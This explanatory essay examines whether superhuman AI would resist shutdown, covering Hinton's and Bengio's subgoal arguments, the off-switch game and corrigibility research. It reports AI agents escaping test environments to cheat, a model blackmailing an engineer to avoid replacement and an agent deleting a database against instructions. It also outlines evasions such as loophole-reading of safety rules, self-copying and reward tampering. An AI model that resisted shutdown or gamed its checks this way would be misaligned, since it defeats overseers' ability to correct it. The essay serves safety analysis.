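# Would a superintelligent AI resist being shut down, and how much caution does a small chance of catastrophe warrant?

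## What exactly is being claimed?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). Both argue that an AI system far more capable than people would have reason to avoid shutdown, almost regardless of its goal, and that this could end in catastrophe or human extinction. They also argue that even a small probability of such an outcome calls for great caution.

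The first argument is a prediction about machines, and the second is a view about how to make decisions. People often confuse the two in public debate. For example, a sceptic objects that people can always switch the machine off, and a supporter answers that even a 1% chance of extinction is too high. The objection is to the first argument, but the answer defends the second.

### How developers train an AI agent

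A current AI model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or "weight", that training can change. Programmers choose a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line.

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to imitate what people have written, along with images and video. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio pointed out that the people who wrote the text were pursuing goals, so the patterns a model reproduces include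 those goals.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which resembles animal training. The model produces behaviour, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio distinguishes three uses of the method. The first rewards correct answers that a computer can check, which teaches the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The second rewards completing tasks that require using software tools or dealing with people. The third, alignment training, rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict they would approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if they were still coming.

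Developers then connect the model to a memory, a web browser and other tools, and the result is an agent: a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. The goal is usually an instruction that a user types in ordinary language, though training can also instil goals that nobody wrote down. A subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. An agent with instructions to book a flight has the subgoal of getting into the airline's website. (The literature also says "instrumental goal".)

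Words such as "pursue" and "try" are shorthand here. Bengio compares them to saying that a plant seeks sunlight, which describes a mechanism and makes its behaviour predictable. The argument does not require the system to be conscious.

Training can produce what researchers call misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, developers can train a system toward a badly chosen target. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Second, a system can learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent walked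 past it to the old spot. The agent could still get around as well as before, but it had learned the wrong goal, and more skill would not have corrected that.

### Superintelligence, and where AI stands in late 2026

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. An AI could be dangerous before reaching that threshold. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses a looser term, "superhuman", for an AI that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks. According to Bengio, the skills that would make such an AI a threat include strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology. An AI that was poor at robotics could still pay or manipulate people to do its physical work.

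No AI system is superintelligent yet, but the prospect is no longer remote. As of December 2026, AI agents regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The leading companies also use AI for a growing share of the research that goes into their next models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, but its evidence stops before December 2025. Since then, Bengio recounts, agents have broken out of their test environments to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Those incidents fall well short of a lasting escape from human control, but they make it hard to treat the subject as science fiction.

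### The argument in five claims

Set out in full, the case runs as follows.

1. People will build superhuman AI agents, up to and including superintelligent ones.
2. Some of these agents would try to avoid shutdown.
3. Some of those that tried would succeed.
4. The result could be a catastrophe, or the extinction of humanity.
5. Even a small probability of such an outcome warrants great caution.

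The word "some" is important in the second and third claims. Hinton and Bengio defend a stronger claim, that nearly any goal would give a capable agent a reason to stay in operation. The argument doesn't require this, because one agent that succeeded in resisting might be enough. Showing that most agents would accept shutdown would therefore weaken the argument but not refute it. An experiment in which a model resists shutdown supports the second claim but not the third.

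Each of the first four claims presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(disaster by this route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₂ is the probability that some agents would try to avoid shutdown given that people build them, p₃ the probability that some would succeed given that they try, and p₄ the probability that disaster follows given that they succeed. A person who gives each step a 50% chance gets an overall probability of about 6%. At 90% a step, the figure is about 66%. Moderate doubt at every step therefore leaves a small but far from negligible probability. The argument needs the fifth claim, a principle about small probabilities, to handle this case, but would not need it if disaster were nearly certain.

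Bengio offers a similar exercise, a poll for experts built on four statements. A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone will then deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic. C is that someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation. D is that existing defences will protect humanity anyway. The risk is then roughly:

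P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

If B and C are independent, the middle factor is the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a probability of 50%, B 20%, C 30% and D 80%. The middle factor is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and the total is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2, or 4.4%. Without B, the deliberate misuse, the total falls to 3%. So an estimate of "the risk from AI" can include a good deal of risk that has nothing to do with machines avoiding shutdown, and anyone who quotes one in support of the five claims has to check what went into it. Bengio also makes all four statements conditional on society making no relevant change to its structure or regulation, so the product is a forecast only of what happens if nobody acts.

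The first four claims are factual. Some are about the future, but experiments, theorems and engineering experience all bear on them. The fifth is about how to decide, and no experiment on an AI model could confirm or refute it. It has to be supported by ethics and the theory of choice under risk.

A person can accept either part without the other. An engineer might put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, because shutdown looks easy to guarantee, and still think that far too great a risk for eight billion people to take. An economist might put it at 10% and favour strict safety rules on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, but reject the fifth claim as a general principle because it seems to forbid any technology for which someone can imagine a disaster. The two could agree on every policy while disagreeing about both the likelihood of disaster and the principle for deciding how much caution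 it warrants.

The fifth claim also has weaker and stronger versions. Bengio writes that "we should take even a small probability" of catastrophe seriously, given how large the harm could be. Taking a risk seriously might mean paying for research into it, while "great caution" might mean not building the technology at all. Much of the disagreement about this claim is over which response it implies.

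### Three different bad outcomes

The fourth claim covers three outcomes that people often discuss as if they were one. The first is extinction, in which everyone dies. The second is a catastrophe that harms a large share of humanity or its institutions but leaves survivors who might rebuild. Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy in this category, alongside mass death. In the third, few people or none die, but humanity permanently loses control. AI systems run the economy and government, and people live under them, perhaps in comfort, but nobody can correct the systems or turn them off.

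Loss of control generally means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that official definitions differ on how lasting it has to be, in a review for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* adds that there is no clear path to regaining control. When a coding agent wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions, its users had arguably failed to direct it reliably, which would meet the first definition. The incident did not meet the second, because they had no trouble regaining control.

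Stix and colleagues propose three grades instead. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control, such as extinction, is maximally severe and permanent. To arrive at these grades, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. That share probably overstates how prominent extinction is in the literature because, as they note, its economic damage is unusually easy to calculate.

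However, the scheme uses the same economic figure to rate each scenario's severity and persistence, so it has no category for an outcome that is permanent but not especially destructive. A comfortable but irreversible loss of control is such an outcome, and the review also leaves human disempowerment out of its scope. This may be the hardest of the three outcomes to judge. It would follow more directly from the third claim than extinction would, because an agent that nobody can switch off has already escaped control, whereas killing everyone takes further steps. How bad it would be depends on values, and reasonable people differ a great deal on those.

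### From Turing to the warnings of 2023

People have worried about switching off intelligent machines for nearly as long as computers have existed. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, considered whether machines might come to think better than people. He said people could perhaps keep them subservient by cutting the power at well-chosen moments, but would still feel humbled as a species. His talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, from about the same time, was blunter. In it he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and would not die, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Historians still argue over how much of this Turing meant as a joke.

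The same talk contains an early sketch of reinforcement learning, in which a schoolmaster teaches the machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A mechanic stands by and may return the machine to an earlier state if he suspects a fault. Turing did not discuss whether the machine might interfere with the mechanic.

By 1960, a checkers program could beat the man who wrote it after practicing for 10 to 20 hours. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew a lesson from this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If a machine is faster than its operators, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.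 Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they need to make certain beforehand that the goal they give the machine is what they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

A year later, in the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener answered people who insisted that learning machines pose no new danger because we can turn them off at will. "But can we?" he asked. To turn a machine off effectively, he argued, someone has to know that the danger point has come, and building the machine doesn't guarantee that they will know.

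Neither Wiener's factory nor the enchanted broom of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", another favourite example, resists being stopped. The broom keeps fetching water because the boy doesn't know the word that stops it. Wiener argued for something close to the third of the five claims, that people might fail to stop a machine in time, without relying on the second. The idea that a machine could have its own reason to prevent shutdown came later, and Hinton's and Bengio's argument depends on it.

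Bengio and Hinton both went public with their concerns in 2023. Bengio had thought superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. Hinton, who had worked part-time at Google for a decade, left that spring to speak freely about the dangers, CNN reported. The regrets he expressed in Fortune (2023) were about misuse by "bad actors", which is statement B in Bengio's poll and could happen even if AI had no reason to avoid shutdown.

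On 30 May 2023 the two joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a one-sentence statement. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The statement doesn't give a probability of extinction or explain how it would happen. Someone could have sincerely signed it with engineered pandemics in mind, or while thinking the danger very unlikely. The signatures are therefore better evidence that many experts accepted some version of the fifth claim than that they agreed on the second or third.

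## Why do Hinton and Bengio expect an AI to avoid being switched off?

Hinton and Bengio both expect an AI to avoid being switched off mainly because it can't finish its task once it is off. An agent that is good at working out what a task requires will see that it has to stay on. Staying on is a subgoal, like getting into the airline's website to book a flight, so the AI doesn't have to fear death or dislike people to pursue it.

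Researchers call acting to stay in operation self-preservation, whether it is a subgoal or a goal in itself. Shutdown resistance is broader and covers any behaviour that prevents or delays shutdown, whatever the cause. A program that doesn't respond to the off command because of a bug resists shutdown in this sense, but it isn't preserving itself. Hinton and Bengio predict that an AI would avoid being switched off and explain why, but their explanations could be wrong even if the prediction is right.

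### The chess robot and the coffee robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument before either man issued his warnings. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) uses the harmless-sounding example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot chooses its actions to win as many games as possible, it has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while unplugged. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire more computing power, though its designers asked for neither. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

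Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, stated the idea more precisely in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and popularized it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine won't necessarily have humane aims. His instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same few subgoals, which he listed as surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. People still use both men's papers to explain current events, as the investor Tomasz Tunguz did in a post about the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in 2026.

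The second item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals unchanged, matters a good deal for software. A program can have many copies, so an agent might lose nothing by being shut down if a successor with the same goal carried on. But it would have a reason to resist retraining that changed its goal, even if the retraining left it running.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's dead, so even a trivial goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Unlike Omohundro and Bostrom, Russell blames the practice of giving a machine a fixed objective that it treats as certainly correct. A machine that was unsure what people wanted could take an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was doing something wrong. Russell and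 his colleagues have also studied this possibility mathematically.

### Hinton's argument from subgoals

In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton said he first became alarmed about AI's potential capabilities in early 2023, while he was trying to run language models on hardware that used far less electricity. He came to think that digital computers have an advantage no brain can match, because identical copies of a network can each study different data and then pool what they have learned. He concluded that machines would overtake people sooner than he had expected.

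Much of what Hinton said in public in 2023 was also about AI's abilities. In October he predicted that AI systems would talk people out of switching them off, having learned from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli" (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). In a Toronto lecture he guessed that they "will take over" because they would be much more intelligent than people (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). Neither remark explains why an AI would want to stay on or take over. Hinton had suggested a reason in May, at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference, when he said that a system able to form its own subgoals would soon settle on getting more control.

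Hinton gave a fuller version in July 2025, in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He said an agent has to be able to form subgoals because hardly any task consists of a single step. Someone in Switzerland who wants to reach North America, for example, first has to get to an airport. Power helps with almost any goal, so an agent that wants to get things done will come to see the use of having more of it. It will also see that it has to survive to get anything done. Hinton first called the result a "self-preservation instinct" and then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

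The correction is central to his argument. Instincts come from evolution or from a designer, and a designer can leave them out. It is much harder to keep an agent from reaching a conclusion through planning, because customers pay for its ability to plan. An engineer could stop an agent from forming subgoals, but the agent would then be unable to do tasks such as booking a flight.

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that an AI will quickly develop two subgoals "if they're smart", one "to stay alive" and the other "to get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He added that there is good reason to expect this of any kind of agentic AI. The condition "if they're smart" implies that self-preservation should become more common as models improve, other things being equal. After AI agents escaped from their test environments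 in the summer of 2026, Hinton again warned that smarter AI would be harder to control (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

Hinton told The Atlantic in September 2026 that a really smart AI would also be better at understanding what people meant by an instruction, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. More intelligence might therefore make people safer, but only if the AI's main concern was their well-being. At present, in Hinton's view, its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. He also said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". His argument now relied more on an AI's reasons to take control than on its reasons to survive. An AI could take control of something, including its own off switch, simply because people were slow and kept making mistakes.

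Hinton also expects some people to build in self-preservation on purpose. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said the makers of a battle robot would want to give it goals such as "don't get wiped out", along with something like the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, so that it would run away from a bigger robot. This is hard to dispute, since any army would want its expensive equipment to try to avoid destruction. The makers would have to train the robot to avoid an enemy's missile without resisting its own operator, and the training might not work perfectly.

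Competition between AI systems could have a similar effect. According to the magazine Noema, Hinton expects superintelligences that compete for resources to go through a kind of natural selection, which would favour the ones most intent on preserving themselves and gaining control. No individual system would have to work out that these goals were useful, because systems without them would lose. But this could happen only if many such systems were already competing without effective supervision, so it is a better explanation of how a bad situation might worsen than of how one would start.

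Hinton often backs this up by asking how many cases there are of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. When he asked a podcast host in June 2026, the answer was "Zero", according to Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. The year before, Hinton had allowed one exception, a baby and its mother. The question bears mostly on the third of the five claims, whether an AI that resisted would succeed. It is fairly weak evidence, because the known cases are people and other animals, which evolved to look after themselves and their kin and weren't designed to accept control. The exception may be more informative. A mother looks after her baby because she wants to, not because it outwits or overpowers her, and Hinton's preferred remedy is to build AI that cares about people in the same way.

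### Bengio's four routes

Bengio accepts the subgoal argument, but he has always presented it as one of several ways an AI could come to preserve itself. Each depends on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one may still have to accept another.

**People could give an AI the goal of surviving.** In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio asked how anyone could be sure that nobody would program a superhuman AI to survive. About a year later, his *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* suggested that a small minority might do so because they would welcome AI overlords, perhaps valuing intelligence more than humanity. This argument doesn't depend on how AIs develop goals on their own, and one such person with access to a powerful enough system would be enough. Because this would be deliberate misuse, the natural defence is to control who has access. Better training methods would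 not help much against someone determined not to use them.

**Innocent tasks could make avoiding shutdown a subgoal.** Bengio agrees with Hinton on this, and argues that telling the AI to permit shutdown might not prevent it. Suppose an AI has a main goal and must also follow safety instructions that people have written in ordinary language. The instructions can only approximate what those people mean. This isn't a problem if the goal is easy to achieve under every reading of the instructions. If the goal is hard, the AI's search for a solution will tend to find readings that satisfy the letter of the instructions but not their spirit, much as a company's lawyers find gaps in the tax code. For example, an instruction not to disable the off switch doesn't explicitly forbid persuading the operator not to use it, or starting a second copy of the AI on another computer.

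In a talk published as *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio connected survival to preserving goals, as Bostrom had. An AI that learns that further training will overwrite its goals has a reason to prevent the training or fake its effects. The same reasoning could explain why an AI would copy itself, or even build an improved successor. A copy with the same goals may still achieve them after the original is gone.

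**An AI could seize its reward mechanism and guard it.** If reinforcement learning led a system to pursue a high score for its own sake, the surest way to get one might be to take over the program or the people that do the scoring, which researchers call reward tampering. People would presumably try to undo this, so the system would have a reason to keep them away from the controls and to stay switched on. Bengio points out that trying to hold on to the reward mechanism amounts to an implicit goal of self-preservation.

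This route depends on what the system learned to pursue, however harmless its original task was. A model rewarded for good code during training might learn to pursue good code, its users' approval, or the reward signal, and only the last leads directly to tampering. Bengio's observation that models keep behaving as if rewards were coming, long after training has ended, is consistent with all three.

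**AI could learn self-preservation from human writing.** In 2023 Bengio wrote that AI systems designed in our image would certainly have a goal of self-preservation. By April 2025 he was calling it "a plausible hypothesis" that models pick up this goal, among other human goals, in pretraining. In September 2026 he argued that imitation may reinforce the subgoal, because survival and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing.

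Whether self-preservation is imitated or a subgoal affects when a model is likely to resist shutdown and what might prevent it. If it is a subgoal, we would expect a model to resist only when doing so helps with its task. If the model is imitating people, it might resist when the situation resembles a familiar story about a threatened machine, even if resisting doesn't help with its task. Changing the training text might weaken an imitated goal, but a capable planner could still work out the subgoal without having read about it.

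Bengio's tone changed less than the evidence he could cite. In 2023 he wrote that self-preservation "may emerge" as a subgoal. In the 2025 talk he described experiments in which models had made plans to avoid replacement, and concluded that a self-preservation goal "seems to be present". In his September 2026 post he tried in part to explain AI agents' misbehaviour outside such experiments, but he still called his explanations hypotheses.

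To predict future systems from current ones, the post treats an AI as a search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals. The search is approximate but improves as models become larger and train for longer. Bengio therefore recommends predicting how more capable agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This step links the older theory to present-day neural networks, but it is open to question because a network might get better at every task its developers give it without coming to behave like a single agent with one consistent set of goals across those tasks.

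### Where they differ

Hinton said in May 2024 that he and Bengio had "very similar views about the dangers". They do, but Hinton generally says that AI *will* try to preserve itself, while Bengio tends to say that it may. Bengio also gives imitation more weight as a separate cause. Hinton has mentioned it mainly when discussing a test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. In July 2025 he said the model had learned to do this by absorbing text from the internet and had "figured that was a good policy", an explanation that combines imitation with planning.

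Hinton and Bengio differ more strikingly over consciousness. In June 2026, Hinton said of AI models, "I believe they're already conscious" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). He told the podcast that he doesn't talk much about machine consciousness because it puts people off the rest of his message. Bengio avoids the question by treating words such as "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism, and on this point his wording serves the argument better.

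Omohundro and Bostrom were reasoning about ideal agents, which have fixed, clear goals and always choose what serves them. Hinton and Bengio are talking about trained networks, whose goals nobody wrote down and nobody can reliably read off from the weights. Such a network could avoid shutdown for reasons the older argument didn't cover, such as habits it picked up from novels. But the subgoal argument is also weaker for trained networks, because it is most compelling for an agent that pursues one goal consistently.

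They also differ over what has gone wrong. Russell blames the machine's certainty about its objective, while Hinton thinks the problem is that its main concern isn't human well-being. Bengio objects to building agents at all, because an AI that only made predictions and had no goals of its own would have no reason to preserve itself.

### What the argument assumes

A little arithmetic helps to show what the subgoal argument needs. Let *a* be an agent's chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running, and *b* the chance that the goal is achieved anyway if someone shuts it down. Let *s* be the chance of a shutdown, and suppose that the agent has some way of preventing one. Prevention then raises the chance of success by *s* × (*a* − *b*). The agent has a reason to resist if

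*s* × (*a* − *b*) > *c*

where *c* is everything that counts against resisting, measured on the same scale. If *a* is 90%, *b* is zero and *s* is 10%, the left-hand side comes to 9 percentage points. An agent that cared about nothing except its task would resist whenever doing so cost less than that.

The argument applies only to an AI that cares about what happens later. A chatbot that cared only about its current answer would gain almost nothing from running for another hour, so *a* and *b* would be nearly equal. A guest on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) made the related point that loss of control may not be much of a worry if an AI doesn't want anything long-term that takes more resources. This is somewhat reassuring about short errands, including fetching coffee in Russell's example, but less so about agents that work on a project for days. The gap between *a* and *b* also depends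 on what would replace the AI. If a replacement with the same goal had an 88% chance of success, the benefit of resisting in the example would fall from 9 percentage points to 0.2. The gap would remain large if the replacement had different goals.

The agent must also know that it could be shut down, and know of some action that would make shutdown less likely. Wiener's bottle factory met neither condition, but it would be unwise to rely on a more capable system being equally ignorant. Models train on an enormous amount of writing about AI, including, as Bengio noted in his 2025 talk, research papers on how to control them. An agent that can plan a long project around power cuts and staff holidays can presumably plan around its own shutdown.

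Finally, the agent must not have a stronger goal of accepting shutdown. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, without manipulating or obstructing them. In the inequality, a corrigible agent has a very large *c*. A subgoal gets all its force from the goals it serves, so an agent that cared more about accepting shutdown than about finishing its task would have no reason to resist, however clearly it saw that resisting would help with the task. Similarly, a salesman may realize that lying would close the deal and still care more about being honest. Mind Revolution doubts that corrigibility could last, arguing that self-preservation will win when it conflicts with concern for people, because the AI reasons its way to the first and only gets the second from training. That doesn't follow, since self-preservation reached by reasoning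 is still a subgoal. The difficulty is in training the system to prefer accepting shutdown and making that preference strong enough. If it turned out weaker than the developers intended, the agent might accept shutdown on every small job they tested it with and resist on a large one, where it had more to lose.

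## Does shutdown resistance follow from having a goal?

Suppose an agent has a task that is worth 1 if the agent finishes it and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that someone will shut the agent down first. The agent can prevent this by disabling its off switch, but doing so reduces the total value by 0.02. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, the expected value is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. An agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value will therefore disable the switch.

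This is the earlier inequality with new numbers. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about how closely a real AI would resemble this agent, which has one goal, is certain what the goal is worth, and gives no weight to what the person who can shut it down wants. Changing any of these features can change the result.

### No survival instinct needed

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker both deny that intelligence brings a drive to survive or dominate. They argue that animals have such drives because evolution favoured ancestors that had them, and that a machine without that history could be highly intelligent and not care about its own survival. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both men for the view that worry about such drives in AI comes from treating AI systems as if they were people.

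LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence doesn't have to come with these drives, but the agent in the example interferes with the switch without having any of them. People might also give an AI a goal of self-preservation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, suggests that well-meaning people could do this just because they wanted a more human-like companion.

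LeCun gave a better answer in a 2019 online debate with Russell, Bengio and others. He argued that only an incompetent designer would give a powerful machine an objective without building in safeguards. He thereby conceded that such an objective could be dangerous, which leaves the practical question of whether anyone can write an objective that makes an agent useful without also giving it a reason to resist shutdown.

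### The off-switch game

In the first example, shutdown happens at random, but people usually have a reason for switching a machine off. Suppose the operator shuts the agent down only in the 10% of cases where the task has gone wrong and finishing it would do harm, valued at −1. If the agent counts that harm, preventing shutdown is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.78, while leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, so the agent now does better by leaving it alone.

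*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) turns this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the human.

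If the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch working, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by waiting and strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

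Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong call with probability *e*, then waiting is worth

0.5 × 10(1 − *e*) + 0.5 × (−8*e*) = 5 − 9*e*

This beats acting at once, which is worth 1, only while *e* is below 4/9, or about 44%. That seems generous, since few operators would do almost as badly as a coin toss. But the margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

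| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what the human wants learns nothing by waiting for the human to decide whether to switch it off. Waiting doesn't improve the outcome even if the human is perfect, and makes it worse if the human ever makes a mistake. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

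A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, the human errs less often when more is at stake, and allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. With β = 5, the human would wrongly stop an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 about 45% of the time. Even so, a robot that is certain of an action's worth has no reason to wait for the approval of a human who sometimes errs.

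An agent with a goal won't necessarily resist shutdown. If its goal is to do what people want, and it is unsure what that is, it has a reason to keep its off switch working. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain, which would presumably happen if it studied people for years. If its confidence were justified, this might do little harm, since it would bypass people only to do what they wanted anyway. An agent that was confident and wrong would be much more dangerous.

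### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this could happen. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what people want by observing what they do. In Carey's example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. The machine doesn't know which, so it has the kind of uncertainty recommended in work on the off-switch game.

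There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine doesn't allow for this. A faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the true value is −50, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. This is more than the human can gain in the rest of the game, so the human would be better off not playing.

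Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine uses the same mistaken beliefs to decide whether to obey it. The machine is uncertain about the wrong thing, and it calculates that continuing is better in every case it considers.

Carey then considers a machine that has to shut down when told to, whatever it believes. The human can now get an average of 0.9 from the game, because a faulty machine does no damage. But the problem comes back if the machine can find a route that avoids the point where the instruction takes effect. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorem is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". People need the button most when everything else has failed, possibly including the machine's understanding of what they want.

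*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the agent has all the information the human has observed. The second is hard to meet in practice because an operator may have seen a news report or had a phone call that the agent has no information about.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues more optimistically that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, so an agent with any concern for the consequences should become much more willing to stop. This argument is persuasive if the agent's picture of human values is roughly right. It wouldn't help with Carey's faulty machine, which mistakes a disaster for a good outcome. But that machine's values depend on a single sign in a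 formula, while today's models learn about human values from an enormous amount of text. They can still learn the wrong thing, but probably not through such a simple error.

### Corrigibility as a design problem

Another approach is to make the agent accept shutdown whatever it believes about people. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what this would require in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Thorstad summarises their criteria, a corrigible agent would accept correction and shutdown honestly, would tend to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and would preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed.

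The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the right reward is surprisingly hard to set. In the first example, a reward of 0.5 for shutdown would raise the value of leaving the switch alone from 0.90 to 0.95. Interfering is worth 0.98, so the agent would still interfere. With a reward of 1.5, the agent would rather shut down than do its job, and would have a reason to press the button itself or frighten its operator into pressing it.

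One way to set the reward for shutting down is to give the agent exactly what it would have expected to get by carrying on, which Armstrong called utility indifference. The agent then has nothing to gain or lose from shutdown itself, but any small side effect can change what it does. Carey points out that an agent would dismantle its shutdown mechanism if reusing the computing hardware in it brought even a trivial benefit. The agent would also have no reason to repair a broken shutdown button, which Soares and his colleagues wanted it to do. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

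The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a different approach, which is to build an agent that acts as if it will never be shut down. Some standard learning algorithms already work this way. Such an agent takes no precautions against shutdown, but it also wouldn't prepare for it by, for example, leaving its work in a state that someone else could pick up.

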